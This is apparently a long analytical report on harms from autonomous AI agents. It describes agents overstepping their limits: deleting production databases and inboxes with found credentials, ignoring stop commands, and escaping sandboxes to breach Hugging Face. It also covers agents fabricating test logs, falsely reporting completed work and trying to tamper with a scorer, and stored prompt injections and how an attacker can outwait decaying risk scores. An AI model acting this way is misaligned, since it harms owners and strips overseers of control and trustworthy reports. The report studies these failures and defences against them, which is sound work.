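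One of the more credible cases comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company had deployed an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, which disrupted live transactions. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

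No attacker was involved. The agent averaged more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, so a person who checked the bill once a day would have noticed far too late. The nine-day Discord exchange and this one-hour failure were both loops, but their costs differed by a factor of thousands or more.

Cloud computing can cost more than the model. In May 2026, an owner gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, then repeatedly deployed duplicates of the same setup. The owner noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

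Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the job. The agent misjudged the size of the task, which made the first deployment expensive, and repeating the deployment multiplied the cost. Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so even an owner with a budget alert might have found out only after most of the money was spent.

Two larger figures need more caution. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that one prompt to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, led it to start 826 further tasks on July 10. The $78,000 is the estimated cost of the tokens used, about $94 per task. If the account is right, the problem was the number of tasks the agent started, and limiting the turns in each one would have done little to contain it.

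The other is a widely repeated story about two agents that questioned each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes it to an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, and dates it to 2025. The many retellings add no independent evidence. Such a loop is plausible, but the $47,000 figure is best treated as one person's report.

Financial losses seem to be a minority of the harm that agents cause. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents of real-world damage. Its text classifies 19 of them (14%) as financial harm, but its chart shows 10 (7%). That category also includes bad trades, so runaway bills are a smaller share. However, companies have little reason to publicise an embarrassing bill, and many small losses probably never reach such a list.

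Stolen access keys can produce similar bills even when no agent has malfunctioned. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to run Claude models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses from this kind of theft in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The largest of these losses exceed any of the runaway bills above, so a large AI bill alone is not evidence of a loop.

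### Load on other people's services

A loop that calls an outside service uses that service's resources as well as the owner's. Hou and colleagues found five failures in five projects that could exhaust an outside service's rate limit, the number of requests it accepts from a customer in a given period. The limit protects the service, but once a loop exhausts it, the owner's other programs can be locked out until the period ends.

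Small services may have less protection. The DN42 agent planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, although most of the network's nodes run on small rented servers. One gigabit per second could be enough to fill such a server's connection, so an agent with a large cloud account could overload a volunteer network without intending to attack it. The 20-gigabit figure is a planned rate, not a measurement of damage, and few public cases measure the load from a runaway agent.

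The agent took up the time of DN42's volunteers. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent first asked an administrator to complete its registration, saying that its instructions prevented it from writing code in the project's repositories. Volunteers told it to read the guide and closed the request, then discussed in their chat channel whether they wanted anyone to index the network at all. The community eventually banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part.

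## How agents delete data and break working systems

An agent can delete a company's database with a single call, whereas a runaway loop does its damage over thousands. Usually the agent is doing a routine job when it meets an obstacle, such as a password that doesn't work. Instead of stopping to ask, it searches the machine for another way in and finds a credential (a password or access key) that permits far more than the job requires. It then uses the credential to remove whatever seems to be in the way. Nobody has attacked the agent or asked it to delete anything, and the deletion is finished before anyone understands what is happening.

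*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a bug report from a developer who had asked a coding agent to debug part of a web service that kept returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took secrets from a configuration file and put them into a web request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. The developer could have supplied a harmless test password if the agent had asked.

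### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its database on Friday, April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS founder Jer Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours later.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

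The agent needed an access key to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for Railway's other operations, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this, and that they would never have stored the key if they had.

The agent sent Railway a single request with the key and the volume's identifier. Railway's software did not ask for confirmation or check whether a live service was using the volume, which held the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The request deleted the database and, apparently, its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete.

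On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked all reservations and customers added since then. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the database, although the billing system was still charging them.

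When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the deletion request itself. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the transcript and the question, and can produce a plausible one whether or not it matches what led to the deletion.

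The agent also quoted a rule it had broken, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a database volume. A list of forbidden commands in a prompt is likely to have gaps like this one.

### What Railway recovered

Railway recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. PocketOS and its customers still spent a weekend on emergency work.

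The two first-hand accounts differ about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quoted its documentation's warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Crane had no way of knowing that on the Saturday, and apparently neither did the Railway staff who couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

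Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the access key. Crane complained that every Railway key gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the setup page did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower keys restricted where the holder could act but not which actions the holder could take. PocketOS needed a key that allowed only specific actions, such as changing domains.

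Railway admits that it handled deletions inconsistently. A person who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

Neither account is impartial, since Railway wants customers to trust its hosting and Crane was writing in the middle of a crisis. Crane quotes the chief executive's public reply in his post, then later complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly. Retellings added more errors. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product, and reports a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, in which he says he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were already working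 again with the old backup.

The PocketOS agent was not always-on. It was working on a coding task, and Crane does not say whether anyone was watching, although the alarm within ten minutes suggests that somebody was nearby. The case is therefore not evidence that agents are more destructive when they start work by themselves, but it does show what such an agent could do with the same key. If this happened at three in the morning, the alarm might come after six hours instead of ten minutes.

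### Other deletions, real and mistaken

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported the story in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer's word is the only evidence for it, and the developer has since deleted the post. The speed, about 470 files a second, is believable because a single command can delete a whole folder. The agent was not always-on, since it was doing a job the developer had given it.

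A larger story in October turned out not to involve an agent. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that a production company had let an AI agent into its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and postponed the show to 2027.

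TV4's programme director soon blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not quite rule out AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, then reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement. TV4 was investigating a show made for its own channel, but its finding is better evidence than anonymous sources. The raw footage survived, so the producers have to edit the season again.

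Having a person present does not always help. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team later confirmed a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. Al Hasan and Biswas mention a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Always-on agents have destroyed data too. One of them, an OpenClaw agent, deleted emails from a Meta researcher's inbox.

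### What 547 bug reports contain

Al Hasan and Biswas collected cases more systematically, starting with 16,586 GitHub issues (public bug reports and complaints) about 13 coding tools and models, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to narrow these to 789 issues that described a safety failure. Three people then read those 789 and confirmed 547 in which an agent had caused unintended harm during ordinary work. They excluded setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical effect, and removed duplicates.

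The researchers sorted the failures into 33 risk types, using both these reports and 185 academic papers. One report can count under several types, so the figures in this selection overlap:

| What the agent did | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 |
| Got around an access limit | 100 |
| Lost track of earlier instructions or of the project's state | 89 |
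| Claimed to have done something, with no evidence of doing it | 86 |
| Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 |
| Presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2 |

Destructive operations make up about a quarter of the reports. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer estimated that the agent had compromised 23 days of development. Bypassed authorisation accounts for another 100 reports, or 18%. In one, an agent edited a separate project's files, outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. None of the 185 academic papers covered either type of failure.

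Agents also broke systems without deleting anything. One noticed that a process was using about four processor cores and responded by starting more background servers. Another was told to add code to a live web service without changing anything that existed, but it changed a configuration file, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reversed the change, but it had not.

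The three kinds of false report in the table add up to 189. Al Hasan and Biswas call them deception, fabrication and false assurance, but use these terms to describe the visible output and make no claim about intent. A false report matters more when the agent is unattended, because the owner may see only a message that the job went well, whereas a developer at the keyboard can look at the files.

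The reports also suggest some causes. The researchers concluded that the agent had put finishing the task ahead of an instruction in 244 of them, and had treated a sensitive file or system like any other in 141. These are judgements based on what users wrote, because public complaints rarely include a full record of the agent's run. The researchers tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the surrounding software in only 15 reports, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software.

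Of the 547 failures, 326 (60%) were rated high or critical in severity. That share may overstate how common serious failures are, because people are more likely to report them than small ones and the scale gives high scores too readily. For example, wasting $2,400 in cloud fees has the same score as deleting thousands of lines of code.

Bug fixing and system setup account for more than 65% of the reports, but this may simply be because developers use agents most often for those jobs. Comparing the severity of failures within each type of job avoids that problem. About 65% of bug-fixing failures and 68% of setup failures were high or critical, while more than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation were less serious. This fits the idea that an agent does more harm when its job includes changing a working system.

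The sample ends in January 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and most hosted always-on products. It also consists of complaints about coding tools, whose users generally start the session themselves. That may be why it contains so few loops. Someone at the keyboard can interrupt a loop after a few minutes and may not bother to report it, but usually cannot interrupt a deletion.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

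These 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. The researchers state that nobody can derive a failure rate for agent runs from their data. Calculating one would require knowing how many runs went well, which GitHub does not record.

Cyera's count of 137 incidents of real-world damage has the same problem. The rate would be one in 7,300 if the incidents came from a million runs, and one in 73 million if they came from ten billion. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The cases may still be genuine, and they are useful for learning how damage happens, but the list could be growing only because more people use agents or because journalists are more interested in them.

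Incident databases can overstate damage and also miss failures. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", but the entry is dated April 27, the same day Crane announced that the data was back. A database that relied on the first reports of the Swedish case would contain an AI incident that probably never happened. Al Hasan and Biswas expect public reports to miss many failures inside companies, where staff can fix the damage without telling anyone. Large companies, which have the most systems to break, are probably the worst represented.

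### The chance of an accident over a year

Even a very small risk per run can become substantial for an agent that runs all the time. If *p* is the chance of a serious accident in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent whose heartbeat starts a run every half hour makes 17,520 runs a year. Nobody has measured *p*, the chance of an accident in a single run, but if it were one in 100,000, the agent would have about a 16% chance of an accident that year. An organisation with ten such agents would have an 83% chance of at least one.

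| Accident risk per run | 1 agent, one year | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.7% | 16% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 16% |

To keep one agent's yearly risk of an accident below 1%, it would have to cause an accident in fewer than about one in 1.7 million runs. A full year without an accident is weak evidence that the agent meets that standard, because its owner still could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate as high as one in 5,840 runs. At that rate, the chance of an accident in the following year would be 95%.

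Real runs are not independent, because an agent uses the same model, instructions and permissions every time. An access key with more permissions than it needs also stays in the same file between runs. On most nights nothing goes wrong, so the key does no harm. But when a password expires, every run meets the same obstacle until somebody fixes it.

Accidents should therefore come in clusters. Suppose the average risk is still one in 100,000 per run, but accidents arrive in groups of five. The chance of having any accident in a year falls from 16% to about 3.4%, but an owner who has one should expect four more. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of having an accident in a given year and understate how many will follow if one happens.

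The same goes for a population of agents. Thousands of owners may use the same model and cloud provider, so a faulty update could raise the risk for all of them on the same day. Ten agents with identical settings also provide less protection against a shared mistake than the table suggests, since they may fail together or not at all.

Idle heartbeats further complicate the estimate, because a run that checks an empty inbox and goes idle again carries almost no risk of deleting a database. An owner would get a more useful figure by counting only the runs in which the agent can change or delete something, and estimating the risk for those separately.

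### Speed and delay

How much an accident destroys depends on how fast the agent works and how long it takes someone to stop it. As a rough formula,

damage = the smaller of *r* × *t* and *C*,

where *r* is the damage per minute, *t* is the delay in minutes before someone stops the agent, and *C* is the most damage its permissions allow.

When damage builds up slowly, the delay before someone notices it matters most. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up cloud services for a small development project and chose a database costing $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Checking the bill after one month would have limited the loss to about $400.

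The faster an agent does damage, the sooner an alarm has to go off. The financial company's agent spent about $50,000 on repeated calls in under an hour, or more than $800 a minute. An alarm that stopped it after ten minutes would have limited the loss to a little over $8,000. In the Reddit story, interrupting the agent after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the files, but few people could read the command, understand it and react that quickly.

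The agent at PocketOS did all the damage it could in nine seconds. Crane raised the alarm after ten minutes, but an alarm after one minute would not have reduced the loss either. Only a key with narrower permissions or a delay before the deletion took effect could have prevented it.

The delay still affects whether the owner can undo the damage. Railway's 48-hour window would have been more than enough for Crane, who noticed within ten minutes. But if an unattended agent deleted a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the window would close at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday.

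## What an agent carries from one run to the next

An always-on agent keeps notes, open tasks, permissions and access keys that can affect what it does weeks later. This carried-over state is the main difference between it and an agent that does one job and exits. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain that carried-over state also undermines a simple safety argument.

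If an agent resets after every job, a developer can judge each job by itself, and the agent is safe if its input is clean and its tool calls are authorised. Those checks are not enough when stored information can authorise later actions. An access key may still work after its owner meant it to lapse, and a months-old summary may outweigh newer evidence. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting or removing it.

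Stored state can fail in three ways. It can lose instructions, outsiders or the agent itself can change them, and the software that checks for danger may keep no record from one run to the next.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave her OpenClaw agent access to her real email after it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in the real inbox too, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails.

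Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the loss as hundreds of emails.

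Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction. If so, she had learned little about the risk from her weeks of testing, because the test inbox was too small to cause the failure.

Her diagnosis is plausible but may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the messages she sent while the agent was already deleting had no effect.

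In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent reviewed an inbox under an instruction like Yue's until its context passed 100,000 tokens and the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, but no approval to delete anything. It had deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

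The instruction survived compaction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%). This is good evidence that compaction can cause this kind of accident, but the percentages are less precise than they look because the sessions came from only 20 random seeds.

When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A model can therefore break a rule that exists only in its context. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read her mail, the mail service would have blocked the deletions regardless of what the summary contained.

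### What compaction removes

Always-on agents can fill their context windows quickly. If each half-hourly heartbeat added 2,000 tokens to the main session, the context would grow by 96,000 tokens a day, and an agent with a 200,000-token limit would need compaction about every two days.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what repeated compaction removes. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the existing program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

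By the tenth compaction, 64% of the rules were gone. If every compaction had removed the same share of the surviving rules as the first, the figure would have been about 97%. It was lower probably in part because the models differed so much. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain when the cheating started.

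Results were milder in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated survived the next compaction. Summaries omitted only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover many product requirements from its own files, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

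Wang and colleagues reported a much lower average, with only 17% of constraints surviving compaction. They mostly tested open models, and inserted a single rule at the start of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens. Results for GPT-5.4-mini alone ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the type of conversation. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the best current agents, but it shows how often compaction can lose a rule that nothing else in the conversation repeats.

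Where the owner puts a rule strongly affects whether an agent still follows it after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The violation rate rose from zero before compaction to 30% afterwards. Chen set compaction to be aggressive, so 30% is not a typical rate. In a smaller test with three of the models, the violation rate did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the fixed instructions that the software preserves, but rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction. Violations rose far more for company-specific rules than for general safety norms, which models often follow without being told.

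Whether a constraint survives depends on whether the owner's original words are in the part of the context that the software keeps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that constraints disappear because the software rewrites the context, not because it shortens it. That seems too simple, because one method that Wang and colleagues tested keeps the five most recent turns without rewriting them, and it lost practically every rule placed at the start.

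Both research groups found that storing rules separately from the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages and add them back after compaction, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, even when planted text was designed to make the summary omit the rule.

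### Instructions that outsiders can change

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term memory in ordinary text files. As Shapira and colleagues explain, the software adds the instruction files to the context on every turn, so a rule saved there survives compaction. But the agent can edit all of these files, including its operating instructions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that this lets the agent adapt to its owner, but also means that an attacker who influences what the agent writes can influence its later sessions.

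Ordinary prompt injection usually affects only the run in which the agent reads the hostile email or web page. In a stored prompt injection, the agent saves the instruction, or a conclusion drawn from it, and treats it as part of its own guidance in later runs. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) notes that such attacks are hard to trace once the original message is out of view. An owner who looks into a strange action may find only a routine request and a note in the agent's own memory.

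Shortening stored memories can make this worse. Suppose an agent reads an email in which a supplier says its invoices need no approval. If the software later shortens the note to "this supplier's invoices need no approval", the supplier's claim looks like the owner's policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memory systems dropped qualifications of this kind in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

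*Taming OpenClaw* also recommends checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's state that the software can restore. The owner still has to work out when the bad entry arrived, because restoring a later checkpoint would bring it back.

Shapira and colleagues showed that an outsider can change an agent's guidance without touching its files. A researcher playing the outsider persuaded Ash, one of their OpenClaw agents, to help write a document of rules for managing a Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the outsider could still edit the document. After the outsider added new rules, Ash removed people from the server, sent unauthorised emails and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

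Anyone inspecting Ash's memory file would have seen the same link before and after the change. The researcher had to remind Ash to consult the document, so the agent did not act entirely on its own. On an always-on agent, a heartbeat checklist that mentioned the document could serve as the reminder.

Agents in the same study rejected cruder attacks: instructions hidden in an image and more than 14 variations of messages with fake authority tags. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and a single success is weak evidence of how often the same approach would work on newer models.

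### Drift without an attacker

An agent's behaviour can also change as ordinary memories build up. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical office assistant that stores one patient's records and later includes them in a reply to another patient with the same illness. It includes them because they match the new question, not because anyone has attacked it.

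Measuring this kind of drift is harder than counting mistakes over time. When the researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. They therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and tested each copy with the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without the memory and the unsafe content could have come from the memory.

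These violations tended to become more frequent as memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents like OpenClaw. Reordering the memories made little difference, so their amount and content seem to matter more. The researchers chose some requests because they had caused trouble in a pilot test, so the results do not show how often ordinary users would see a violation.

Harmless facts about an owner can also loosen an agent's safeguards. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that a remembered preference for speed or low cost could change the settings an agent chose for its tools, including whether an action needed approval and whether the owner could reverse it.

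The evidence on drifting goals is more reassuring. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market and then sent messages urging them to favour the environment instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many continued to depart from the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

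That result matters to an owner who upgrades the model but keeps the old transcript and notes, because the new model may copy the old one's mistakes. However, the simulations used 2025 models and lasted only a few dozen steps, which an always-on agent can take in a day.

### Safety checks that start afresh

An agent may keep notes from one run to the next, but Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Does Not Compose* that the safeguards in wide use keep no such record. For example, if a safety check blocks a strange payment request on Monday and the sender rewords it on Thursday, the agent may have a note about the sender, but the check has no record of Monday's refusal.

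A safeguard has per-trajectory reset (a trajectory is roughly one run) if its record of violations, level of suspicion and temporary permissions return to the same starting values before every run. Such a safeguard never combines evidence from separate runs.

As with accidents, a small risk in each run adds up. A safeguard that stops 95% of attacks has about an even chance of failing at least once in 14 independent attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts are not independent, because a fixed rule that blocks a message once will block the same message every time.

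Their main theorem does not rely on that assumption. If all the information a check receives over a series of runs, including any memories the agent recalls, follows the same probability distribution in an attack as in innocent work, the check must raise the alarm equally often in both cases. It could then catch 90% of attacks only by stopping 90% of innocent work. A more capable model would not help, but extra evidence could, such as a record of where each request came from and which requests the software had already refused.

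The condition is demanding, and resetting the check is not enough to meet it. If earlier parts of an attack reappear from the agent's memory, even a check that has just been reset may recognise them. The theorem therefore describes a worst case and does not prove that every check that resets will fail.

An obvious fix is to carry a risk score from one run to the next and let it fade, but an attacker can wait for it to fall. If suspicious evidence has a score of *ρ*, and the score is multiplied by *γ* after each run, it falls to *γᵏρ* after *k* runs with no new suspicious evidence. With *ρ* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.7, the score is 0.56 after one such run and 0.39 after two. If the software blocks risky actions only while the score is at least 0.5, the attacker has to wait two runs, which takes one hour with a heartbeat every half hour.

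Wu and colleagues' alternative, LoopHarness, works outside the existing safeguards and keeps its own records between runs. It checks where new work came from, detects tampering with memory, reviews results and limits the number of suspicious irreversible actions. Its risk score normally fades, but it never fades again once a fixed rule detects a serious violation, such as forged authorisation.

Under their assumptions, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

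*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*,

where *B* is the number of suspicious actions that triggers a halt, *m* is the most irreversible actions possible in one run, and *δ* is the minimum chance that the reviewer catches a run containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules missed. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the limit is eight actions, whether the agent runs ten times or ten thousand. The weak point is *δ*, because the tests do not establish that any such minimum holds against every attack.

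In a test with 1,000 simulated attacks, 0.1% succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the alternatives. When there was no attack, agents using LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the target tasks. The attacks were designed to exploit evidence that ordinary safeguards discard, and each type targeted a particular part of LoopHarness, so the test mainly shows that those parts work as intended. It used ten-step episodes, one random seed and one set of models.

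A separate test used attacks that left more evidence within a single run. Ordinary safeguards worked much better against these attacks, which succeeded in 2.9% of five-step episodes and 6.2% of ten-step episodes, with no further increase at twenty steps. LoopHarness reduced the success rate to zero at all three lengths.

LoopHarness's lasting risk score is a problem for an agent meant to run for months, because there is no safe procedure for clearing it. When attackers tried only to trigger the score, the agent did not finish all its tasks in any episode. A single false alarm could have the same effect, and the agent would then stay restricted until somebody intervened.

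## Agents that act outside their assigned environment or resist being stopped

The loops and deletions described so far ended once somebody noticed them and revoked a key, cancelled the servers or stopped the machine. To cause lasting disruption, an agent would have to keep going after that, which means doing four things:

1. Get out of the environment its owner assigned to it.
2. Obtain computing power, or the money to rent it.
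3. Copy itself to machines its owner does not control.
4. Keep enough copies running while people try to remove them.

METR analysed this threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", when it was mostly a forecast. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, and researchers have directly tested whether agents can copy themselves.

Whether the copies last depends on how fast they spread and how fast people remove them. Let *R* be the average number of working copies that each copy sets up before people remove it. With *R* = 0.8, ten copies would produce about 40 more on average and then die out. If *R* were 1.5, the same ten copies would lead to about 577 in the tenth generation alone. An agent that sets up one copy a week and survives for five days has an *R* of about 0.7, so removing each copy within five days would end the outbreak.

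Every copy also needs a computer to run on. If renting one costs $2 an hour, for example, the copy would have to earn or steal $48 a day.

Skill at breaking into computers helps with all four steps, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the danger. Always-on agents start partway through the first step, because their owners usually give them internet access and working accounts.

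### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in sandboxes without internet access, but they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

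OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and on May 12 one of them left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board. The notes remained after the runs ended, much as an always-on agent's memory does, although nobody had given these agents a shared memory.

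OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after heavy agent activity knocked it out, and the rebuild also cleared the board. By July 8, agents had started another board and were back on the internet. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found in the agents' transcripts that about 1,200 agents used the new board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

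Many of these agents already had their flags. Within four hours, the group had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. The most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and infrastructure to share. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether a flag had been obtained by cheating, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

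Hard tasks seem to have made this worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. Fortune (2026) reported that agents also got into an application on Modal, another cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

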